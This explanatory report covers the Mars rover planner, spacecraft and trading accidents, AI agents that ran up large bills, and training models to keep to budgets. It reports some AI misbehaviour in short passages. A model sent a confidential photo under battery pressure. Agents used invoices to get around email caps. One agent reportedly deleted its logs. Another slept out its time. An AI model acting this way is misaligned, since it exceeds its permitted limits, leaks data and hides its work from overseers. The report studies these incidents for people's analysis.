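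The barrier methods have proofs, but confidence in the planner's handling of energy comes mainly from testing. Parjan and Gaines describe how the team tested 154 requirements, often by simulating plans that the rover had already carried out. The team found and resolved 57 problems.

### What the planner has achieved

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days. In that time the rover carried out 11,864 activities, drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores. Faults in the new system had never forced operators to go back to fixed schedules.

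These totals show that the planner works on a real mission, but not how much the rover would have done without it. Optional activities, which run only if there is energy and time to spare, are better evidence of a benefit. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to its planned activities. Chien thinks the planner helps more by reducing the number of days the rover spends recharging.

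The rover could not use all the energy it saved. In the early months, it had to discard 20% of that energy because its battery could hold no more. Waldram adds that the models on Earth predicted a lower charge than the rover really had, so operators planned less activity than it could have handled. The planner also kept the rover's computer awake to stop the battery from overcharging, which used more charge than discarding the excess would have. Operators could recover some of the savings by adding optional activities and letting the battery run lower.

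The mission filed 159 incident reports between October 2023 and March 2025. Waldram counts 25 as related to the new system, including changes to the tools used on Earth, and six of those involved activities that failed. All these results come from the laboratory that built the planner, though it reports the problems in some detail.

### Language models directing a household robot

The robots described so far use conventional control software. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models at Andon Labs by having them direct a small wheeled robot with a camera, a distance sensor and a tray. At each step, the model chose an action such as driving forward, going to a point on a map, taking a photograph or returning to the charging dock. It could also check the battery and send messages to people.

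The robot's job was to deliver butter. Five tasks tested parts of the job, such as finding the packages and working out which one contained butter. The sixth was a complete delivery, which had to end with the robot back on its dock within 15 minutes. Each model attempted each task five times. For comparison, three people controlled the robot through a web page with the same tools the models had, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

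| Operator | All six tasks | Complete delivery | Planning a route in stages | Waiting for the pick-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 23% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With five attempts per task, one run changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. The models are also more than a year old. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robots, did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

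The robot always started with enough charge, so the scores don't show whether a model would keep enough to get home. But some of the mistakes would matter on a low battery. In the route task, the robot could travel at most 4 metres at a time, and the models repeatedly chose points in a straight line to the destination, ignoring the walls. A model that planned its return this way would underestimate the energy it needed. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Opus's 60% on this task to luck, because the robot had drifted round the corner after several failed attempts.

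A robot can also return to its dock too soon. In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, and six seconds later it docked, before anyone could have taken the butter.

Sharrock and colleagues used low batteries in a separate test of how models behave under pressure. They led the models to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send one but revealed where the laptop was. Sharrock and colleagues report no comparison with a full battery, so the results can't show whether the threat of losing power affected either model's decision.

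### The run in which the robot could not dock

The idea for that test came from an accident early in development. The robot was running low on charge and the dock had malfunctioned. After each failed attempt to dock, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was directing the robot, received the same instruction to try again.

At first the model responded sensibly. It reported that the battery was at 19% and not charging, suggested reasons for the failure and recommended that a person step in. But it kept receiving the same instruction, and after about twenty attempts it was producing pages of mock error messages, a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking.

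This is a single anecdote about an old model and a faulty dock. The researchers could not reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but it produced nothing like those monologues.

A barrier function would not have rescued the robot either, because without a working charger no movement can keep *h* from falling. The robot could only save power and call for help, so the model's early requests for a person to step in were the right response.

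## Official investigations of automated systems that used up propellant or capital

The proofs that a robot will get home assume that it has correct information about its position and its rate of energy use. Investigators and operators have documented three spacecraft and a stock-trading program that used up propellant or capital because they had wrong information about their position, the time or the work already done. All four systems used fixed programs, which follow rules that engineers wrote in advance and do not learn.

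### DART

In April 2005, NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology), a spacecraft meant to find the MUBLCOM satellite and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. NASA did not release the full accident report because it contained export-controlled information. According to NASA's public summary, *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the mission cost $110 million and met none of its 14 requirements for work close to the satellite.

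DART's software kept an estimate of its position and velocity and corrected it using measurements. A simple version of such a correction is

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (measurement − old estimate),

where *K*, the gain, sets how far the software moves towards the measurement. If the estimate is 100 metres and the measurement is 120, a gain of 0.5 gives 110 and a gain of 0.1 gives 102.

When its estimate differed too much from the measurements, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the readings of a GPS receiver. The receiver's velocity was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, which adds up to 108 metres in three minutes if uncorrected. The gain was too low to correct this error, so the estimate drifted until the software restarted again, about every three minutes throughout the mission. The wrong data made the thrusters fire far more than planned.

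The team had several chances to prevent this. It never installed a fix for the known velocity fault, and its simulator assumed that the receiver measured velocity perfectly. Engineers also lowered the gain late in development and did not test the change properly because of pressure to launch on schedule. After the accident, investigators used pre-flight test data to show that the original gain would have broken the cycle.

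Ground staff noticed the high fuel use as DART left its waiting orbit, about 40 kilometres behind the satellite, and realised that the mission would probably end early. They could not intervene because DART had no way to receive commands.

DART detected that its fuel was low about 11 hours into a planned 24-hour mission. It had hit the satellite shortly before, closing at 1.5 metres a second while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating. The collision-avoidance software used the same faulty data. DART began its programmed departure 3 minutes and 49 seconds after the impact. It moved away, released its remaining fuel and entered a short-lived orbit, as planned.

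DART's minimum-fuel limit worked but triggered too early, with about 30% of the fuel left, because the software overestimated how fast the spacecraft was using fuel. Investigators calculated that the remaining fuel would have kept the mission going for some minutes, but not long enough to complete it. An equally large underestimate would have been more dangerous, because the tank might have run dry before the limit triggered.

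### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first flight, on 20 December 2019, carried no crew. The rocket released the capsule on a path that fell short of orbit, and the capsule should have fired its own engines about 31 minutes after liftoff to reach orbit.

Starliner's software used a clock to work out which phase of the mission it was in, and the capsule set that clock by reading the time from the rocket. In its update on the independent review of the flight, NASA says a coding error made the capsule do this before the final part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time. The clock was wrong by 11 hours, according to The Space Review's *The year of commercial crew comes to an end, without crew* (2019).

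The Starliner capsule did not fire its engines when it should have, and its software behaved as though the manoeuvre was under way or complete. A spacecraft's orientation can usually drift within a small range, called a dead band, and its thrusters fire only when it leaves that range. Starliner used propellant to hold its orientation more precisely than it needed to. NASA's administrator at the time, Jim Bridenstine, wrote in a post reproduced by Science 2.0 (2019) that the capsule had switched to narrower dead bands and burned more fuel than expected to stay within them.

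Controllers soon noticed the problem, but their commands did not get through in time. Officials first blamed a gap between relay satellites, and Boeing later suggested that the capsule was pointing the wrong way. The review team traced the communication fault to radio interference. Controllers put Starliner into a stable orbit, but by then it had too little propellant to approach the station.

NASA's update mentions no automatic limit on propellant use. People decided to cancel the docking, and the capsule landed safely in New Mexico two days later. Starliner had used up the propellant for docking but kept its reserve for the trip home. Two astronauts training for the next flight told SpaceNews and other reporters that a crew could have given controllers more options.

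### Hakuto-R

The Japanese company ispace tried and failed to land its first Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. According to ispace (2023), the lander completed its planned braking and was upright and moving at less than 1 metre a second. Its software then estimated its altitude as zero, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface.

The lander's sensor had measured the altitude correctly. On the way to the landing site, the craft passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude jumped. Engineers had included a filter to protect the lander from a broken sensor, and it rejected the correct reading as a fault. The software then kept ignoring the sensor and relied on its own estimate of the altitude.

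After the scheduled landing time, the craft kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then probably fell to the surface. At less than 1 metre a second, it would have needed more than 83 minutes to descend 5 kilometres. A lander descending at a steady speed has to support its full weight with its engines throughout, so a slow descent from a great height uses a lot of fuel. With a correct altitude estimate, the craft could have come down faster and slowed only for the last few metres.

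The company had changed the landing site after completing a major design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. In its account, the company mentions no check that compared fuel use with progress. The software had some evidence of a problem, because a craft at zero altitude should not still be descending long after its planned landing time. But a fuel limit that only turned off the engines would have made the craft fall sooner.

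The company lost its second lander in June 2025, even with a better altitude filter. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that investigators identified problems with the lander's speed and an altitude sensor.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, described what happened in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

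The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. To buy 1,000 shares, for example, it might send ten orders for 100 shares each. It was supposed to count the shares bought and stop at 1,000.

A function in the router, called Power Peg, had once done this count correctly. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left its code in place. In 2005, engineers moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012, they added a new feature and activated it with the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

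When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old code and kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in others.

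Starting about 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The company had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees did not usually read them. After the market opened, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made the problem worse, because the old code on those servers began sending excess orders too.

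### A limit that was not connected

Many of the unwanted trades went into a holding account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed that limit. If all of Knight's final positions had built up there at a steady rate, the account would have reached the limit in less than a second.

A monitoring screen let managers see large positions building up, but it did not show the limits or raise an alarm, so a person had to know each limit and notice that Knight had exceeded it. The display also lagged during heavy trading and then gave inaccurate figures. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

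One of Knight's trading groups used software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit and loss limits. The company had not applied a similar control to the router.

The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, already required brokers to do so. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject any order that would take it past a preset threshold. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that "credit" thresholds generally apply to customers and "capital" thresholds to the broker's own trading. A simple check on either is

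current positions + outstanding orders + new order ≤ threshold.

Suppose a broker with a $10 million threshold holds positions worth $6 million, has another $3 million in outstanding orders and wants to send a new order for $2 million. The total would be $11 million, so the software should reject the new order. A check that ignored outstanding orders would calculate $8 million and let it through. Knight's existing position limits, which covered only some of its trading groups, also ignored outstanding orders.

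The rule lets each broker choose the dollar threshold, but the broker must be able to justify it and explain how it meaningfully limits risk. If an electronic system helps carry out a trade, the check before the trade must be automatic. The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, so a customer cannot raise its own limit. A separate part of the rule requires controls that reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates.

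If Knight had capped its total positions at $500 million, the router would have reached the cap in about three and a half minutes at a steady rate, and a proportional loss would have been about $35 million. The cap would have prevented most of the damage but not the error. The SEC found that Knight lacked a control to compare the orders leaving the router with the customer orders entering it, which could have revealed the fault much sooner.

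The SEC's market access rule did not prevent the failure at Knight. The company's compliance staff had concluded that it met the requirements, but their review did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made changes to address that problem but did not review its controls more broadly. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists other firms that set unreasonable thresholds or none, and some that had poor controls over temporary increases.

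### Wrong estimate or wrong gauge

The table compares what each system measured with what its software concluded.

| System | Measurement | Software's conclusion | Spent | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | GPS velocity, wrong by 0.6 m/s | 130 metres from the satellite and retreating, at the moment of impact | About 70% of its manoeuvring fuel | Minimum fuel level; acted after the collision |
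| Starliner | Rocket's time, read too early | Engine firing under way or complete | Propellant needed for docking | No automatic limit mentioned; people cancelled the docking |
| Hakuto-R | Correct altitude | On the surface | All its propellant | No limit mentioned |
| Knight Capital | Completed trades, recorded in another system | Customers' orders still incomplete | More than $460 million | $2 million on one account; not connected to trading |

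In all four cases, the system used too much propellant or capital because it misjudged its progress towards a subgoal, not because it misread how much remained. A correct estimate of progress would have removed the cause of the excess use. Correcting only the reading of what remained would have given DART a few more minutes and would probably have changed nothing for Starliner or Hakuto-R. Knight's staff might have reacted sooner to a better display, but the router would have kept sending orders until someone stopped it.

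The distinction between measuring progress and measuring resource use is not always clear, however. DART's fuel gauge was also wrong, and Knight's monitoring display was slow and inaccurate. The number of shares a program has bought measures both its progress and its spending, so Knight's missing count was a fault in both measurements. Starliner's clock also measured a resource, time, although the software used it to judge progress.

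Blaming each accident on a single fault also oversimplifies it. *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft's Failure, Chief Investigator Says* quotes DART's chief investigator, Scott Croomes, telling reporters, "There was not one single cause." According to NASA's summary, removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented the accident. Investigators can also stop too soon. In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), Jared Isaacman, a later NASA administrator, complained that the investigations of Starliner's first two flights often went no further than the immediate cause.

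The four accidents show that an accurate gauge is not enough if a system uses propellant or capital based on a wrong idea of what it still has to do. Four famous cases can't show how often estimates fail compared with gauges.

DART and Hakuto-R also show how hard it is to design a rule for handling conflicts between estimates and measurements. When the two differed too much, DART's software discarded its estimate and restarted from a faulty measurement, while Hakuto-R's software discarded a correct measurement and kept a faulty estimate. Neither rule is right in every case, so a system needs an independent way to check which source is wrong. The DART investigators recommended that future spacecraft have a collision-avoidance sensor completely separate from their main navigation sensors.

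An enforced limit would have helped Knight more than Hakuto-R, because Knight could safely stop. It could have stopped sending orders at any time, and each minute saved would have reduced the loss. Hakuto-R would have fallen if it had stopped using fuel 5 kilometres above the Moon. A lander needs a limit that takes effect while it can still change its plan, such as a warning that it has used more fuel than expected for its estimated altitude.

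### What carries over to learned agents

Language-model agents can make the same kind of mistake about progress. In Vending-Bench, some agents could check their bank balance but misjudged whether their goods had arrived. A coding agent that misreads a test result could keep using tokens to repair a program that already works. A token meter would show how many tokens the repairs used, but not that the repairs were unnecessary.

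Knight's unconnected limit is just as relevant, because an enforced limit works the same way whether a fixed rule or a language model proposes the spending. A person watching a dashboard may be too slow to stop either one. Limits also matter for software agents, some of which have run up large cloud bills.

Other lessons apply less well to learned agents. Knight's router could not read the emails about Power Peg, but a language model could read such a warning and might act on it. It might also detect that a lander could not be at zero altitude and still descending. But it could just as easily miss the contradiction, as most of the models in BAGEN apparently missed that a puzzle had become unsolvable. These accidents give no evidence of how often a learned agent would detect such problems.

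Learned agents can also fail in ways that these programs could not. Two agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial used invoices to get around their email caps, while none of the four systems tried to get around a limit. Anthropic's employees talked Claudius into a bad purchase, which a customer could not have done with Knight's router. Limits for learned agents therefore have to withstand attempts to avoid them as well as ordinary errors.

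It is harder to find out why a language model agent overspent. DART's investigators could identify a setting and show that its earlier value would have prevented the repeated resets. A language model can behave differently each time it runs, so one successful rerun after a change would not show that the change had fixed the problem. Investigators would have to repeat the task many times with and without the change and compare how often the agent overspent.

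## Reports of software agents that ran up large bills

The SEC examined how Knight Capital's software worked before publishing its findings, but accounts of software agents that ran up large bills in 2026 come mostly from onlookers, journalists and companies that sell or run AI tools. These accounts often leave out whether the agent had a budget.

### An accounting agent that kept retrying

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, publishes findings from its work with clients, including the report *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) covers the report in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill's (2026) headline summarises the case: *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

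A financial company used an agent to investigate anomalies in its accounts. The agent's formatting tool failed on a record with a corrupted null value, a marker that normally means a field is empty, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. It could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

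Retrying makes sense when an error may go away by itself, as when a server is briefly busy, but a corrupted record is likely to cause the same error every time. At an average of about $3.33 per call, the agent would have spent about $33 if it had handed the record to a person after ten calls.

That average is surprisingly high. At the GPT-5 price of $1.25 per million input tokens, $3.33 would buy about 2.7 million tokens, more than most models can read at once. The agent may have used a more expensive model or paid for other services, but Churchill doesn't explain in the summary what the calls were.

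The case comes from a company that investigates such incidents, which makes it more credible than an anonymous post, but the client is unnamed, so outsiders can't check the bill. Churchill, whose own company runs agents, argues that nobody had told the agent how far it could go. This is an inference, because the summary doesn't include the agent's instructions.

### A network scan on oversized servers

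DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet's main connections. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a member's account of an agent that tried to join in May. The agent said its user wanted an index of the network. The agent had a key to the user's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers. The user shut the agent down after about 24 hours and faced a bill of $6,531.30.

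*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent chose five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 gigabytes of memory. It planned to scan at 20 gigabits a second, with spare capacity in case a server failed. Cross says a rented server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job.

The agent also reran the same setup template when it hit errors, and each attempt created duplicate servers and load balancers, which spread traffic among servers. Most of the bill reportedly came from these duplicates. The size of the bill partly supports this. If five servers had produced the whole bill in 24 hours, each would have cost about $54 an hour, far more than machines of that size normally cost to rent, so duplicates, data traffic or both must account for most of it.

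Cross mistook Lan Tian for the agent's operator, though, and so is a weak source for the details. The claim that AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894 also comes from Cross. Lan Tian saw the agent's dealings with the network firsthand, but not the decisions inside the operator's account.

Members of the network may have added to the cost when they tried to mislead the agent and trap it in a tarpit, a site that keeps automated visitors busy with endless nonsense. The agent stopped when its operator shut it down. Cross describes it as resisting shutdown because it kept going until then, but the network members were strangers with no authority over it.

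### Subtasks, reviews and waiting in Codex

An agent can also multiply its spending by starting other agents. Suppose each agent may start three others. After five levels, the first agent has led to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 more. Even if every agent, including the first, stays within a $10 limit, the job can cost $3,640.

Something similar contributed to a fault in OpenAI's Codex in June. 虎嗅网's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that some users lost their whole usage allowance after sending one message. OpenAI found several causes acting together. Codex was reviewing code automatically too often, splitting tasks into extra subtasks and repeating failed work in the background. The usage figures were also wrong because the system attributed some background reviews to other models.

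The explanation in this case comes from OpenAI, which runs the system and can see far more than a customer can. It also shows why blaming "the agent" for a large bill can be misleading. Automatic reviews are a feature of the product, so a user could have lost the allowance even if the model had made sensible decisions throughout. The allowance did limit the damage. Users had to stop working when it ran out, and OpenAI restored it twice within 48 hours.

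Agents can also use many tokens while they wait. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, a blog post by the software company Relux Works, examines goal mode, a setting that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn. Only one of the available models had a tool for pausing. The others had to keep checking whether a job had finished, rereading a history of hundreds of thousands of tokens each time.

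Suppose the history is 300,000 tokens long and the agent checks once a minute. In an hour it reads 18 million tokens only to learn that the job is still running. This would cost $22.50 at the GPT-5 price, or $2.25 with a 90% discount for cached text.

In the company's archive of 3,808 Codex sessions, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens. On average, each used about 72 times as many as an ordinary session. People probably choose goal mode for longer jobs, so waiting may explain only part of the difference.

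A much larger claim about Codex is too poorly sourced to count as evidence. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), by the same writer, describes an agent that was asked in July to check a user interface. It reportedly started 826 subtasks, switched to a more powerful model and deleted most of its logs. Neither the user's own account nor any reply from OpenAI has been found. The $78,000 is an estimate that is hard to check without the logs.

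### How quickly the money went

Some bills build up too slowly for anyone to notice. In *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a coding project that used Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. The table compares the project's average rate of spending with the rates in the two cases above.

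| Case | Reported cost | Time until someone noticed or stopped it | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Under 1 hour | More than $50,000 |
| DN42 scan | $6,531 | About 24 hours | About $270 |
| Amazon's coding project | $1.8 million | Nearly 5 months | About $500 |

InfoQ (2026) points out that cloud billing alerts arrive roughly a day after the spending. An alert about the accounting agent would have arrived long after the money was spent. An alert about the DN42 scan would have arrived at about the time the operator stopped it anyway. At Amazon, a day's delay would have cost only about $12,000, so an alert could still have prevented most of the loss if someone had acted on it.

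The Amazon total is also the least informative about how agents behave, because a project of that size may involve many agents and people, and the $1.8 million could be the sum of many decisions that each looked reasonable.

### Whether the agents had a limit

A large bill, like a trading loss, is evidence of disobedience only if the agent knew about a limit. Neither the accounting case nor the DN42 case meets this condition.

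In its first message to the network, the DN42 agent said that its AWS key would expire the following week. The expiry date enforced a time limit but did little to limit spending, because seven days at the first day's rate would have cost about $46,000.

The same message mentioned a restriction on writing code in shared repositories. The agent said that it needed its user's explicit permission to write code, and asked the network's administrators to create the necessary records instead. It evidently took that restriction into account, at least at first. It mentioned no restriction on spending, so it may have assumed it didn't have to consider money.

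The operator seems to have learned only part of this lesson. When it stopped the agent, the operator blamed the cost and promised a smaller replacement with a restricted key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits a second. A slower scan needs less equipment, but an agent could still rent far too many servers to run it.

The Codex users had an enforced allowance, which capped the total but didn't ensure that they got useful work for the money, because the system spent it badly. In the other cases, stating a budget might not have been enough. In the INTENT experiment, GPT-4.1 mini often overspent even when it was given the costs.

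Automatic top-ups can remove a spending limit that the user thinks is there. Suppose a user pays $20 into an account and sets it to add another $20 whenever the balance falls below $5. An agent that spends $15 an hour would use $150 in ten hours, and the account would refill seven times. Without top-ups, the agent would have had to stop at $20. The agent couldn't work out its total spending from the balance alone, which would stay between about $5 and $25 however much it spent. It would also need a record of payments into the account.

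### Bills caused by thieves

Some large bills for AI use result from theft rather than an agent's overspending. Criminals steal the credentials for other people's AI accounts and use or sell the access, a practice known as LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such attacks have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud charges.

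Overspending by an agent and spending by a thief can look the same on an invoice. InfoQ discusses the DN42 case alongside one involving stolen credentials because billing alerts arrived slowly in both. The comparison is useful for designing alerts but less so for judging agents, since a thief's spending is no evidence of whether an agent can keep to a budget.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

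To estimate how often agents overspend, researchers would need to know how many runs finished without trouble. Those runs don't make the news, such as when an agent tries a corrupted record three times and then asks for help. But companies have good reason to keep embarrassing bills private, so the published cases may be only a small share of the total. These biases distort a reader's impression in opposite directions, and researchers can't tell from the reports which is larger.

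Incident collections don't show how often agents overspend. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, but it covers all kinds of damage, not just overspending. Cyera also sells AI security products, so it benefits if readers think such harm is common. Even if every entry is accurate, calculating a rate would require knowing the total number of agent runs.

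Surveys of companies can show what share of companies had an incident, but not what share of agent runs led to one. In the article on DN42, Cross cites a Cloud Security Alliance report in which most companies running agents had at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. A company with one incident in a million runs counts the same in that figure as a company with one in ten. An incident may also have nothing to do with money.

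Someone who searches for runaway agents will find several accounts of the same event, which makes a few cases look like many. The accounting agent appears in Mandiant's report, in a news story about the report and in a blog post about the news story. The DN42 scan led to a member's blog post, a long online discussion, several articles and an entry in a public list of agent failures.

Reports of large bills could also become more common just because more people are using agents, even if the agents aren't getting worse. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If large accidental bills had doubled in number over the same period, the rate per user would have fallen by more than 60%. The rate per run might have fallen further, since people were also giving agents more work. More than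 a tenth of users ran three or more Codex agents at once at some point each week.

Companies that provide agents can best measure how often agents run up large bills. Johnston and colleagues analysed Codex use with an automated system designed to protect users' privacy. A provider could use similar records to count how many runs had a spending limit, how many exceeded it and by how much. It would need to count advisory and enforced limits separately, and to identify runs with no limit, which can produce an unexpectedly large bill without breaking any instruction.

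## Training agents to keep to a budget

A developer whose agent keeps overspending can try training it to keep to a budget. Researchers first did this for single answers, where the only thing to control is how long the model reasons before replying. They have since trained agents to manage time, tool calls and steps over many turns.

### Controlling the length of reasoning

Stating a limit in the prompt works badly when the limit is tight. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o mini to add up the hours in someone's week of after-work activities. The model used 258 tokens when the prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning. With a limit of 50 tokens in the prompt it used 86, and with a limit of 10 it used 157. They saw a similar rebound on college maths questions. They suggest that a model that can't meet a limit ignores it and reasons at length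 again.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to follow such requests using reinforcement learning. Each prompt asked the model to think for a certain number of tokens, between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |requested length − actual length|,

with α set to 0.0003. A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long or too short therefore scores 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length scores 0.

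This version, L1-Exact, loses as much for stopping early as for running over. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

0.5 + α × (limit − actual length), kept between 0 and 1.

With the same α, a correct answer scores 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under the limit, 0.5 if it is exactly at the limit and 0.2 if it is 1,000 over. A correct answer that runs slightly over the limit still scores higher than a wrong one that stays within it. L1-Max often did better than L1-Exact with as little as half the tokens, so L1-Exact was probably using extra tokens on easy problems to reach the requested length.

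On maths problems, the average length of L1-Exact's answers was within about 3% of the requested length. But answers that are too long offset those that are too short in that average, so if a user asks for 1,000 tokens twice and gets 800 and 1,200, the average error is zero. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel, was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%.

L1 has to track the length of its own output, whereas *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model reminders. As the model writes, the program running it inserts a special marker for each eighth of the budget. The model was first trained on worked examples, with each budget set to the answer's length rounded up to the next multiple of 50 tokens. Most answers therefore ended just before the limit, which taught the model to stop when it had finished instead of padding. It was then trained with reinforcement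 learning, on budgets that fell in stages from 6,000 tokens to 2,000.

The model kept 47% of its answers within a 2,000-token limit when trained only at 6,000 tokens, and 87% when trained at every stage down to 2,000. Markers placed at each eighth of the budget also gave better results than markers every 50 tokens, so more frequent reminders are not necessarily better.

In these tests, the program cut off any reasoning that reached the limit and made the model answer. *Star Elastic* (2026) describes the same kind of cutoff in NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano models, which may then have to answer from incomplete reasoning. A model that has learned to finish in time should need the cutoff less often. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) instead trains a model to set its own token budget for each question and keep to it. This could reduce waste, but the model's budget may be larger than the user's.

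### Why a token limit is not a time limit

An agent also spends time waiting for its tools. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time for a run of *N* steps as

*t* = (*g*₁ + *d*₁) + … + (*g*_N + *d*_N),

where *g* is the time the model takes to generate its text at a step and *d* is the delay from the tool.

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, and at each one it writes for three seconds and then waits for a tool to reply. The run takes 40 seconds if each reply takes one second and ten and a half minutes if each takes a minute, but the agent uses the same number of tokens either way.

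The length of the delay also affects which model does best. Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3 models of six sizes the same amount of time to play text adventure games. In one game with no tool delay, the model with 8 billion parameters beat those with 14 and 32 billion when each had between 50 and 120 seconds, because it could make more moves. With a delay of about 50 seconds per call, all the models made a similar number of moves, and the largest scored best in all four games.

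They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to manage its time. It first learned from a million worked solutions by a larger model that had a timer and various time budgets, and from the opening moves of games played by another model. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that depended on both time and accuracy:

- A late answer earned nothing, even if it was correct.
- A wrong answer in the right format earned a fixed amount if it was on time.
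- A correct answer on time earned that amount, an accuracy reward and a bonus proportional to sin(π/2 × time used / time limit).

The bonus rewards the model for using its time, but it levels off near the deadline. A correct answer earns 71% of the bonus at half the time limit and 99% at nine-tenths. The model therefore gains almost nothing by using the last tenth of its time, and it loses the whole reward if it misses the deadline. During training, the researchers also scaled the reported generation time up or down to imitate slower and faster computers.

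The table shows how often the model finished on time when given three-quarters of the time it took without a limit. AIME and MATH are sets of maths problems, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Worked examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Worked examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
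| Worked examples, then the time-based reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the worked examples. The time-based reward added 6.7 points on AIME, which is only two problems if the set has 30, as the percentages suggest. Reinforcement learning without a time limit had a clearer effect, undoing much of what the examples had taught. Accuracy improved too, from 42% to 52% on MATH and from 27% to 33% on AIME. But even the fully trained model was late on almost half of the problems.

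The trained model reasoned for longer when it had more time, which the untrained Qwen models hardly did. Length alone doesn't show whether the extra reasoning was useful. A bonus for using time could also teach an agent to wait, much as GPT-6 Astra sometimes slept until its time was up. In one published example, though, the trained model had 5.31 seconds for a geometry problem, checked the timer twice and answered after 1.36 seconds instead of waiting.

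The model's average score in the game Zork1 rose from 2.3 to 27.5, but all four test games were among the 16 training games. The scores are therefore weak evidence that it could manage its time in a game it had never played.

### Limits on searches and steps

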